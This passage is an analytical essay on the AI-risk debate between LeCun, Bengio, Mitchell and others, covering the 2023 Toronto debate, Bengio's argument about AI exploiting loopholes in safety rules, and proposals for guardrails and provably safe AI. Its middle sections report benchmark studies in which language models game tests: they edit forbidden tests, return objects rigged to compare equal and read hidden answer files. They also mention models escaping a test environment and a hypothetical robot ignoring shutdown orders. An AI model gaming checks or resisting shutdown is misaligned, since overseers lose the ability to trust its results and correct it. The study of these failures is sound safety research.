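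By late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is far beyond what any dog can do. LeCun can answer that he was thinking of how well an animal understands the physical world. He told Ng that chess and writing had turned out to be relatively simple for machines, but clearing a table and filling a dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can do, had not. Skill at housework is still a poor measure of when safety becomes urgent, because a machine that can't fill a dishwasher may still be able to break into a computer or talk somebody into something.

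More importantly, he told Griffiths that models that write one word at a time, like ChatGPT, were "intrinsically unsafe". He didn't expect this to matter much, because he thought that scaling them up would never produce human-level intelligence. He bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that could reason and plan and were easier to steer.

The bet runs until June 2028. With a year and a half to go, language models still lead the field. The leading ones now reason at length before they answer and carry out plans using other software, so LeCun might say that part of his prediction has come true. But companies added these abilities by extending the kind of model he distrusted rather than adopting his design with its explicit objective. If he was right that such models can't be made safe, his reassurance doesn't apply to the systems companies are building.

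### The debate in Toronto

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, with Griffiths moderating. *Munk Dialogue on AI* (Munk Debates, 2023) gives the resolution as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and each speaker made a closing statement.

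Von Wendt (2023) summarised the four debaters' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. He warned that he was heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, but his account of each speaker's beliefs largely agrees with the interviews that Griffiths recorded shortly before the debate.

| | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI foreseeable? | Yes | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important parts are missing | No |
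| How likely is an existential catastrophe? | More than 10% | Gave odds only for superhuman AI | As likely as an asteroid wiping us out | Negligible |
| Could an AI go rogue? | Yes | Yes | No, because we won't build an unsafe one | No, because AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Could people use AI to cause a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | No, because good people will have better AI | No, because AI won't make existing threats much worse |

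Tegmark told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A rogue AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, as people drove species extinct by cutting down rainforest for money. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient AI to do it. Or AI might outcompete people. Companies and armies led by AI would beat those led by people, and in the end humans would be neither in control nor economically useful.

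Only the rogue AI has a badly designed objective. The murderer's AI does exactly what its owner wants, and so might every AI in the competitive economy. If Tegmark is right about the last two dangers, safety can't come down to designing the right objective, even if LeCun is right that designers will succeed in doing so.

Bengio's case was closer to the 2019 thread. In his interview with Griffiths, he relied on instrumental convergence and on the mismatch between what we ask a machine to do and what we intend. He didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, because it lacked the deliberate thinking people use to check an idea before acting on it. But many researchers were trying to add it, and digital machines could also share what they learn far faster than people can.

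He had mediated in 2019, but now he was defending the resolution. He said he should have paid more attention to the link between intelligence and power, and had only begun to think it through in the previous few months, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### LeCun: builders will keep control

LeCun agreed with his opponents that machines would eventually surpass people, but he argued that this was not dangerous because people would build them. He told Griffiths that engineers would have to construct human-level AI deliberately, since it would not simply emerge. It would be "another engineering problem", and they would make machines that were subservient and had no wish to dominate anyone. He also argued that companies had no incentive to make a dangerous machine because no one would want to buy one. He repeated his earlier example of the orangutans.

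On malicious use, he said that the good people were more numerous and better funded than the bad ones, so they would have the more powerful AI. This extends his earlier argument about protective machines. As evidence, he told TIME that AI had raised the share of hate speech that Facebook took down automatically from about 25% to 95% in roughly four years. A filter that misses one post in twenty is still well worth having, but a defence against a weapon that could kill everybody would have to be far more reliable.

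LeCun compared the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI to the chance of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. To justify a figure that low, LeCun would have to be extraordinarily sure about how engineers will behave. If there is a 1% chance that he is wrong about builders keeping control, and a 1% chance of extinction if he is wrong, the risk is 1 in 10,000, or ten thousand times as high as the asteroid's. These percentages are invented, and he may think each is much smaller. But he had just said that the machine hadn't been designed yet, which makes it hard to be 99.99% sure of anything about it.

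### Mitchell: no such machine is in sight

Mitchell saw no sign of a machine that would pose the problem, so her argument didn't depend on engineers solving it. She told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, but she thought the systems of the day had no agency or desires. People learn about the world from infancy by acting on it, and much of what they know is never written down. A language model gets only the writing, so she didn't think it could have the same kind of knowledge. People credit it with thoughts and goals because it uses language, and they find it hard to see it any other way.

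Mitchell's best example was a press story in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. She looked into it and found that the model couldn't use the web or hire anyone. A person had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in. She was right to object that the reports left out how much the human had done. But the limits she found were specific to the systems of 2023. Agents that browse the web, write code and run it for hours have since become ordinary products.

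Nor does Russell's argument about the coffee robot depend on the machine having desires in the human sense.

Mitchell's second argument didn't depend on how capable AI becomes. She thought malicious use was the only plausible route to disaster, but that society would survive it. Complex systems are fragile in some ways and resilient in others, she said, and our institutions and technologies form layers that protect us from sudden shocks. She thought AI might spread disinformation, magnify bias and perhaps disrupt whole economies, but that none of this would end humanity. This is a serious argument against scenarios in which one clever machine or one terrorist destroys everything at once. It is weaker against Tegmark's competitive economy, where those institutions willingly hand over their decisions to AI. Mitchell saw no evidence that this would happen, because people were so heavily involved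 in what AI did.

On stage she also argued that a superintelligent AI would be clever enough to understand what people really meant by an instruction. One of von Wendt's readers thought that Bengio and Tegmark missed an easy reply, which was that the AI might understand perfectly well and not care. Russell had given Brooks the same answer in 2019.

Finally, she thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from problems that AI was already causing and might deprive people of some of AI's benefits. She also told Griffiths that it was "great marketing" to say that your system is powerful enough to destroy humanity. Companies may well have had that motive, but Bengio was a university professor who had only recently changed his mind, and he had no such system to sell.

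### The votes

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed, but 92% said the debate could change their minds. Griffiths called the 92% figure extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

The electronic voting failed at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. The first result was 61% for the resolution and 39% against, but the final tally on the debate's page was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two thirds of those who voted still agreed with their opponents.

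The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) concludes that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the tally gives only the net change. The result would have been the same if 20% of the audience had moved towards LeCun and Mitchell and 17% had moved the other way.

Perhaps nobody changed their mind. The organisers didn't say how many people answered the email, and those who did may not have been typical. If everyone kept their original opinion, but 40% of those who agreed with the resolution replied, compared with 46% of those who disagreed, those who agreed would make up 64% of the replies. Even a random sample of 500 people would have had a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is more than the shift.

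Von Wendt tried to check the result by counting raised hands among the people visible behind the stage, and got almost a tie. That group was small and unrepresentative, but the count suggests that the email vote may not have exaggerated LeCun and Mitchell's success. We can safely conclude little more than that Bengio and Tegmark didn't win over many of the doubters, in an audience where nearly everyone had claimed to be persuadable. Even a better count would have measured only how convincing the speakers were.

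Von Wendt had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, and he offered explanations, which he called highly speculative, for why they didn't. One was that Mitchell dismissed the danger so firmly that LeCun looked like a moderate. Another was that she and LeCun used familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology, while the case for danger takes longer to explain. One of his readers thought instead that Tegmark set up straw men and that LeCun and Mitchell made the best points. But this reader still came away slightly more sympathetic to Bengio, because the reader already knew and agreed with everything the other side said.

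Bengio wrote to correct von Wendt's table, which originally gave 10 to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. He explained that the figure was for superhuman AI, not for extinction. It also wasn't exactly his own estimate, because he had got it from a show of hands at a workshop for reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

### Talking past each other

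Five days after the debate, Byrnes published an analysis of it. He was firmly on Bengio and Tegmark's side, and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years at more than 10%. But he thought that all four speakers had often failed to answer one another, and he described five ways in which this happened:

1. They disagreed about whether to count future safety work. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fire. Fires seldom spread through modern cities, so an outsider may think the danger small, but the chief of the fire brigade has to think about it constantly.
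2. They slipped into arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it. The resolution mentioned neither. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, Byrnes wrote, everyone would call it an existential threat.
3. They used their arguments partly to convey a mood about AI and about the people on the other side. Byrnes thought this was probably a good way to win a debate but a bad way to find the truth.
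4. They changed the subject to policy. One can think a problem is large without wanting a particular law against it. Byrnes himself was weakly against the proposed ban on large training runs.
5. They changed the subject to which problems deserve attention, which was mainly Mitchell's doing. Byrnes replied that by this logic climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity from something else. The argument also takes for granted that the existential risk is tiny, which was the question under debate.

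His point about fire explains much of the disagreement with LeCun, who in April had agreed that alignment was a problem somebody had to solve. LeCun came close to accepting the resolution if "poses an existential threat" means that AI would be dangerous without a lot of careful work. But if it means that a catastrophe is likely even after the work people will actually do, the vote was partly about how much the audience trusted engineers.

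Byrnes would have tried to persuade Mitchell by first challenging her confidence about the future. He agreed with her that language models were a dead end, but AI researchers were trying many other approaches, and deep learning itself had been obscure thirty years earlier. He thought nobody should be 99% sure that the field was more than 30 years from any given goal. Thirty years is within the foreseeable future, because people plan that far ahead for pensions, cities and the climate.

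Byrnes also distinguished between two things people call common sense: knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and being motivated by moral norms, such as that it is wrong to murder your friend and take his things. An intelligent sociopath knows plenty of facts and understands the moral norms without being motivated by them, and Byrnes expected AI to turn out like that unless researchers found a way to prevent it. Finally, he thought Mitchell was asking for the wrong sort of evidence. He argued that if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, it would be absurd to call the danger negligible just because nobody had a tested mathematical model of what the aliens would do.

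Byrnes thought the disagreement with LeCun was mainly about engineering. LeCun believed that he knew, in outline, how to build a human-level AI that would serve people. Byrnes believed that the same design would produce machines with a callous disregard for people, as he had argued a month earlier in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. If LeCun accepted this, Byrnes expected him to drop many of his other arguments too. One was that good people could use their well-behaved AI to stop a dangerous one, which requires knowing how to make an AI behave well.

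## Bengio's 2024 argument from incomplete safety rules

Bengio kept debating LeCun after Toronto, and in July 2024 he published a more precise version of his case. In the 2019 thread, he had described Russell's worry about a gap between the rules people give a machine and what they want from it. By 2024 he shared that worry, and he tried to explain when the gap becomes dangerous.

### How Bengio changed his mind

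Bengio's concern about AI risk did not begin with a new argument about objectives. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, he recalled reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. He understood the argument intellectually but didn't take in what it meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his lab were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also assumed that the eventual machines would work so differently from current ones that it was hard to design safety mechanisms for them yet.

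LeCun was still making that last argument in 2023, using turbojets as his example. In Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an imaginary sceptic asks whether anyone could have worked out the rules of air safety before the Wright brothers, and Bengio answers, "I used to think exactly like this".

When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any new design principle. He had spent two years on a method of his own for adding deliberate reasoning to neural networks, so he had some idea of how the remaining gap might close. His estimate for superhuman AI fell from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. (He gave that range 95% confidence in June and 90% in August.)

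The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Bengio that autumn for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Bengio said that five or ten years earlier he might have said of AI systems, "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". He learned from Russell's book that this wasn't easy, then his forecast changed, and he described putting the two together as "one plus one equals two".

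ChatGPT led Bengio to shorten his forecast, which made the problem more urgent but no harder, so it gave him no reason to think LeCun was wrong about objectives. His reasons for thinking so came from Russell and from the reading on AI safety he did in 2023, after which he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

### Companies and the letter of the law

Bengio's May 2023 post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, develops his 2019 comparison with companies. Society wants companies to supply useful things without hurting anybody, but that instruction is hard to enforce. So it gives them a measurable one, which is to maximise profit while respecting the law. Companies then find loopholes. Some pollute because the fine is smaller than the profit, and some lobby to change the law.

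A fine that is too small is like a safeguard term with too little weight, and LeCun's designer can increase the weight. Lobbying is more like a machine tampering with its own objective. A loophole is harder to fix than a small fine because exploiting it doesn't break the rule, so the penalty is zero however large its weight.

The FAQ also gives a way to estimate how much of the danger comes from badly designed objectives. Bengio asked readers for four probabilities. *A* is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. Given that, *B* is the chance that somebody deliberately tells one to do something catastrophic, and *C* is the chance that somebody makes one dangerously misaligned. *D* is the chance that existing defences would protect us anyway. The risk is then roughly

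*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*)

Purely as an illustration, if all four are 50%, the risk is about 19%. If researchers completely solved the design of objectives, *C* would fall to zero and the risk to 12.5%, so two thirds of the risk would remain, all of it from deliberate misuse.

### The argument from S and G

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio started from the claim that people can't give an AI a formal and complete specification of what is unacceptable, only an approximate one, S, presumably in ordinary language. The AI must reach its main goal, G, while satisfying S.

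If the AI can easily reach goal G in a way that satisfies safety rule S under every interpretation, everything works well. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation of S that follows the rule's wording but violates its intent, as a team of lawyers does when it maximises profit within the law. Bengio expected a superintelligent AI to be better at this than the best legal team.

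Suppose the owner of the vacuum robot forbids it to clean while anyone is asleep, and its goal is to clean every room each day. While the family is out at work, the robot can clean every room without breaking the rule. Then a baby arrives who naps through most of the day. The robot can now either leave some rooms dirty or wake the baby and clean, since nobody would then be asleep.

According to Russell's loophole principle, a clever machine will usually get around a rule if it has an incentive to. Bengio adds that the incentive depends on the task. A rule may therefore work for years and then, with no change to the rule or the machine, fail because someone sets a harder goal.

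Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 plans would reach an easy goal, 100 of them harmful, and another 1,000 would reach a hard goal, 990 of them harmful. Suppose also that S catches 99% of harmful plans and lets every harmless one through.

| | Easy goal | Hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless plans that S allows | 900 | 10 |
| Harmful plans that S misses | 1 | about 10 |
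| Chance that an allowed plan is harmful | about 1 in 900 | about 1 in 2 |

S is equally accurate in both columns. The result is worse for the hard goal because so few harmless plans are left that the harmful plans S misses make up a larger share of the remainder. To make the hard goal as safe as the easy one, S could miss only about one harmful plan in 89,000.

Testing might not reveal this. If the system picks at random from the plans that S allows, a designer who tries it on 100 easy goals has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm, but she should expect five disasters on ten hard goals. A real planner picks the plan with the best score, which makes harm more likely if violating the rule's intent saves effort, as it does for the robot with the baby.

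The weak point in Bengio's argument is the figure of 990. Some mathematical proofs are hard because nearly every attempt fails, but a failed attempt doesn't usually hurt anybody. The argument applies only to tasks whose difficulty eliminates honest ways of reaching the goal faster than dishonest ones. Researchers can test how often real tasks are like that.

### Do harder tasks lead to more cheating?

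The best test so far varied only the difficulty of the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models office-like tasks such as searching logs and processing data. Each task had a standard version and a hard one with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. An honest solution typically took 12 steps in the standard version and 23 in the hard one.

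All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard jobs, cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Those two increases are too small to mean much individually, but all 13 models are unlikely to have moved the same way by chance.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in puzzles. They hid the answers in files that the models could open, then made the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. In most games and for most of the five models, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. They counted opening the file as cheating, although the rules of the game didn't forbid it and a model might have been exploring.

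*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of newer models on twenty programming tasks, also found that more of the models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. It reports that recent Claude models no longer have the cheating problem that users complained about in earlier ones, which favors LeCun's side. But *EvilGenie* (2025), which found that models generally cheated less as they solved more problems, warns that the cheating may only have moved to harder tasks. If a model cheats when it is stuck, a better model will look more honest on any fixed set of problems simply because it gets stuck less often.

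These results show that difficulty matters, but cheating isn't always a loophole in Bengio's sense. In Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests for each programming task contradicted its description, so a model could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade changing the tests. Claude models mostly changed them anyway, which breaks the letter of the rule as well as its spirit. GPT-5 and o3 often kept closer to the letter of the rule. For example, they sometimes left the tests alone and returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

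*EvilGenie* found far more cheating on ambiguous problems, but it had only nine of them. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) comes closer to the mechanism Bengio described. When models had a goal of their own and a user with a different goal gave them an ambiguous request, they chose the interpretation that suited their own goal.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared the activity inside models as they wrote stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. They used the difference to measure how badly a task was going. In the open model Qwen3.6-27B, this measure rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible programming task. When they artificially lowered it, cheating on one task fell from 97% to 39%, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. Raising it on another task increased cheating from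 41% to 87%.

So difficulty seems to cause the cheating in that model, at least in part. But the model tends to cheat after a task starts going badly, which makes it less like Bengio's tireless optimiser, and perhaps better training could remove this tendency. The pattern was weaker in a second model. In a third, the measure was just as high in runs where the model failed without cheating.

None of these experiments involved S as a rule against hurting people, which is its most serious role. A model that fakes a test result might still refuse a plan that injures somebody, however hard the task. The evidence therefore supports Bengio's claim about difficulty better than it supports his conclusion about catastrophe.

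### What LeCun could answer

LeCun's usual answer would be to add a term whenever a loophole appears. In the example with the hard goal, about ten harmful plans get past S. If people block each one after it does damage, S is safe after ten accidents at most. Bengio pointed out that we patch laws this way, but he doubted that we would get many attempts against a superintelligent AI. We could tolerate ten accidents that each annoyed some Facebook users, but not if any of them did permanent harm.

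People can also close loopholes before anything serious happens, and this works better than you might expect from Bengio's argument. In one of Thaman's jobs, o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps, instead of the eight or so needed to do the job honestly. When Thaman removed access to the file, the model did the job honestly. Similar fixes reduced cheating across all the models from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models succeeded at their jobs almost as often as before. Thaman expects smaller returns as models get better at finding subtle gaps. Zhong and colleagues saw an early sign of that when they made the tests read-only, which stopped models from editing them but left the other tricks available.

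Giving safety more weight than the goal wouldn't help in the example, because S already has absolute priority. The system never carries out a plan that S flags as harmful, and extra weight can't affect the harmful plans that S misses. A stricter S would help. Suppose it catches 99.9% of harmful plans but also rejects half the harmless ones. For the hard goal, that leaves five harmless plans and about one harmful one, so the risk falls from a half to a sixth.

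For language models, the nearest equivalent is a firmer instruction, and its effect varies a lot. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models but didn't end it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57% of the results as cheating. Telling the models to keep their results valid lowered the rate by only six percentage points. In *ImpossibleBench*, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from above 85% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on larger ones.

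The wording that worked so well told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. This suggests that the best of these answers may be to let the system hand a hard task back. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the larger problems fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models that broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems rarely gave up on seemingly impossible tasks, and that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned.

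In the example, a system could also use S's rejection rate to tell when to stop. S rejects 99 of the 1,000 plans for the easy goal and 980 of those for the hard one. If the system returned any task for which S rejected more than half the plans, it would avoid the dangerous case. But this fails if S is poor at recognising harmful plans. If S recognised only a tenth of them, it would reject just 99 plans for the hard goal too, and the system would carry on as if the task were easy.

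The designer must also make sure the system doesn't lose by stopping. If only reaching G earns a reward, handing the task back earns the same as failing, so the system has a reason to try a loophole. A company has a similar incentive, because customers will pay most for a machine that can do the tasks other machines hand back.

Limiting the search has much the same effect as refusing. Suppose the planner looks at only ten plans, picked at random, and takes the first one that S allows. It will almost always find a plan for the easy goal. For the hard goal, it finds no plan about 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases it finds one, and half of those plans are harmful, so it does harm about 9% of the time.

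This limit is sensible for a household robot but much less attractive for a machine built to cure diseases, because its whole purpose is to find the rare plan that works. *ImpossibleBench* shows the trade-off on a small scale. Letting models submit several attempts instead of one raised their average success rate on ordinary programming tasks from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

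### Designing how a system learns

Bengio also pointed out in the same post that engineers "do not directly design the AI's behavior, only how it learns". What a deep learning system has learned is complex and opaque, so engineers can't easily check it for hidden intentions. Even a perfect S would therefore not guarantee safety, because the system might learn something else that only looked like S in training, as with goal misgeneralisation.

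Thaman's instructions never mentioned cheating, yet the two Claude 4.5 models took no shortcuts on the standard jobs. They had apparently learned something about what people want that the rules didn't state. Gaps in the wording of S matter less if a system has learned the intent behind it, although the results on the hard jobs suggest that this learning was not completely reliable.

LeCun's planner avoids part of this problem because engineers can read its intrinsic cost. But a cost term for human pain would probably depend on a network that has learned to recognise pain, so the difficulty Byrnes raised about learned scores would return.

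The argument from S and G applies more directly to such a planner than to a language model. Bengio had to argue that a learned system will search for gaps in its instructions, whereas LeCun's machine searches by design for the plan that minimizes its cost function. If that function penalized cleaning while the baby sleeps but not waking the baby, the machine would wake the baby in order to clean. LeCun's design therefore answers Bengio's point about learning better than it answers his argument about rules.

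Bengio preferred to remove the goal, G. In the FAQ he was already "quite confident" that a superhuman AI could be useful and safe if it only answered questions and had no goals of its own. He later developed this idea as Scientist AI. But he recognized that somebody could easily write a program that asks such a system how to reach a goal and then carries out the answers.

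## Safety built into the design: proposals from both sides

By 2024, LeCun and his critics agreed that companies could not guarantee how their language models would behave. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that March (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that people who called such models uncontrollable were right. Two months later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users had got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it in detail.

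Both sides concluded that safety should come from a machine's structure, not from training a finished model to behave. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) records LeCun's slogan that AI should be safe by design and not by fine-tuning. Bengio described his own proposal that year as "trustworthy and safe by design". But they had different structures in mind and disagreed about whether anyone could prove a structure safe.

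### LeCun's guardrails

In a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) divided his planning machine's objective into two parts. The task objective measures how far the machine is from its goal, and the guardrail objective consists of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The machine looks for a sequence of actions that minimizes both.

One guardrail LeCun described to Fridman is to obey humans, and another is not to obey a human if that would hurt other humans, "within limits". These rules are close to Asimov's laws of robotics, which LeCun and Zador had quoted in 2019.

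Obedience is the most important guardrail on this list because it lets people stop the machine and repair the other guardrails. Suppose a care robot is taking insulin to one resident when another tells it to switch off. Obeying could hurt the first resident, so the exception lets the robot carry on, which is probably what everyone would want. The words "within limits" cover this exception, which a designer would find the hardest part to write. The robot itself judges when the exception applies, so if it wrongly expected every shutdown to hurt somebody, it would never have to obey one.

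In 2019 LeCun told Russell that simple terms in the objective would be enough. He later told Fridman that guardrails were "not going to be a simple issue" and that there would be no mathematical proof of safety. He expected that some guardrails would be wrong, machines would do unexpected things, and engineers would correct them.

He also extended his comparison with turbojets, saying that engine makers such as General Electric have no separate turbojet safety group because the whole design is about safety and a better turbojet is also a safer one. In the same way, he argued, people need only build better AI. This reasoning works for products whose buyers notice the danger, since an airline won't buy an engine that explodes and a family will return a robot that knocks over their child. It works less well when a product can please its buyers while harming them, as the flattering version of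 GPT-4o did.

LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, but he has kept the design. In slides from April, LeCun (2026) applies guardrail costs to every state the machine predicts and the task cost only to the final one. Unlike V-JEPA 2's formula, this would count a collision with the toddler on the way to the living room.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, spoke at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he expected any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control very quickly. Omohundro and Bostrom had listed both subgoals years earlier. Hinton wanted developers to give machines "maternal instincts", so that they would care for people as a mother cares for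 her baby. He said a baby's control over its mother was the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

He doubted that the alternative, keeping people dominant and AI submissive, would succeed. CNN's Egan quotes him in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*: "That's not going to work." He said machines would be much smarter than people and would have all sorts of ways to get around human control.

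LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own idea. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun listed empathy and submission to humans as guardrails, along with many simple rules, such as that a robot should not run people over or swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife. He said hardwired objectives of this kind would be the machine's equivalent of instincts.

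Hinton's proposal matches only half of this list, since he had just rejected submission. The two guardrails can also conflict. Suppose an elderly man who gets dizzy asks his robot to fetch a ladder. A submissive robot would fetch it, but a motherly one would refuse. The exception LeCun gave Fridman doesn't help, because it covers only harm to people other than the one giving the order. Somebody therefore has to decide which guardrail matters more.

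The conflict is more serious when the order is to switch off. A mother doesn't let her baby decide when she should leave the house, and a machine convinced that it was looking after people well would have a caring reason to ignore their order. Hinton's plan therefore depends on getting the instinct right, whereas LeCun's also uses obedience as a backup in case the empathy is faulty. Hinton would reply that people won't be able to keep a much smarter machine obedient anyway.

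Hinton argued that the maternal instinct should last because most AI mothers wouldn't want us to die, and so wouldn't want to get rid of it. This is Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals, applied to a goal that benefits us. But it applies equally to a faulty instinct. A machine that thought caring for people meant keeping them safely in bed would protect that goal too.

LeCun pointed out that parental instincts have the pleasant side effect of making people and many other animals protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. This gives some hope that a machine's kindness could extend beyond the cases its designers had in mind. But it also suggests that the evolved instinct responds to outward signs, which other creatures can exploit, as when small birds feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest.

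The kitchen knife rule is much easier to build than empathy, because a robot can measure the distance between its arm and a person. Nobody has a comparable measurement for empathy, which was Byrnes's objection to LeCun's cost module. LeCun's simple rules are the most convincing part of his list, but he needs submission and empathy for the situations they don't cover.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed to look for a mathematical proof of safety, which LeCun had told Fridman not to expect. Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wrote most of the text with Joar Skalse of Oxford. At the Bletchley Summit on AI safety, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had discovered how similar their plans were.

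The proposal has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
2. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI itself can be as opaque as a language model, because its outputs reach the world only if the verifier approves them.

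The paper's examples include household robots, so its proposal can be applied to the coffee robot. The specification might say that the robot must never touch a person while it is moving. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list everything a person might do, and that the verifier should prove that the plan follows the rule in every case. This is meant to avoid the need for a model that predicts what a toddler will do, which nobody has.

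Suppose a toddler can run at most 2 metres a second, and the robot takes half a second to stop and rolls half a metre while stopping. In that time, the two can get at most 1.5 metres closer. If the robot brakes whenever she comes within 2 metres, it will stop before she reaches it. The proof uses only her top speed and the robot's stopping time and distance, so it holds whatever she wants or decides to do.

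The proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is about 99% for a trip of 100 steps, but only about 37% for a day of 10,000 steps. Restoring the 99% guarantee for the full day would require a model that is wrong only about once in a million steps. An error in the model may be harmless, so the robot won't necessarily hurt someone on most days, but the proof no longer rules that out.

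For this reason, the proposal doesn't rely on the proof alone. The operators can approve an AI for a limited time and then require a new proof. They can also watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system, since turning the AI off isn't always safe, for example when it is driving a car.

Dalrymple and colleagues draw a different lesson from engineering than LeCun does. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. LeCun told Fridman that nobody had found a general principle for making turbojets safe, and that it took decades of fine-tuning. Both accounts can be true. Engineers still needed experience once they had a better theory of bridges, but they no longer had to learn as much from collapses. Dalrymple and colleagues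 also point out that aircraft are among the machines that must pass exceptionally strict safety certification.

### The two designs compared

Both designs have a world model and a separate statement of what is safe. They differ mainly in how they use them.

| | LeCun's design | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A network that learns by watching the world. The planner uses it to choose actions. | Ideally a model that experts can inspect. The verifier uses it to check the AI. |
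| What counts as safe | Guardrail costs, which the machine minimises along with the cost of the task | A specification separate from the task, which the AI must be able to satisfy completely |
| Check before acting | The planner's own search for the lowest cost | A proof, or a limit on the probability of harm |
| If the rules are wrong | Engineers correct the guardrails after unexpected behaviour | Regulators and the public can challenge the rules and assumptions in advance |

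Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that an AI can fully satisfy, so that it gains nothing by trying harder. For example, Bostrom's paperclip machine could stop counting its paperclips if its specification required only 99% certainty that it had made enough.

They also note that a planner can act as its own verifier if it produces only plans that reach the goal and satisfy a formal specification. LeCun's machine would come close to this if its guardrails were strict limits and its world model were reliable. In 2023 he described the guardrails as terms for the machine to minimise, so an urgent enough task could outweigh them. In 2026 he wrote that they "implement safety constraints", which sounds stricter.

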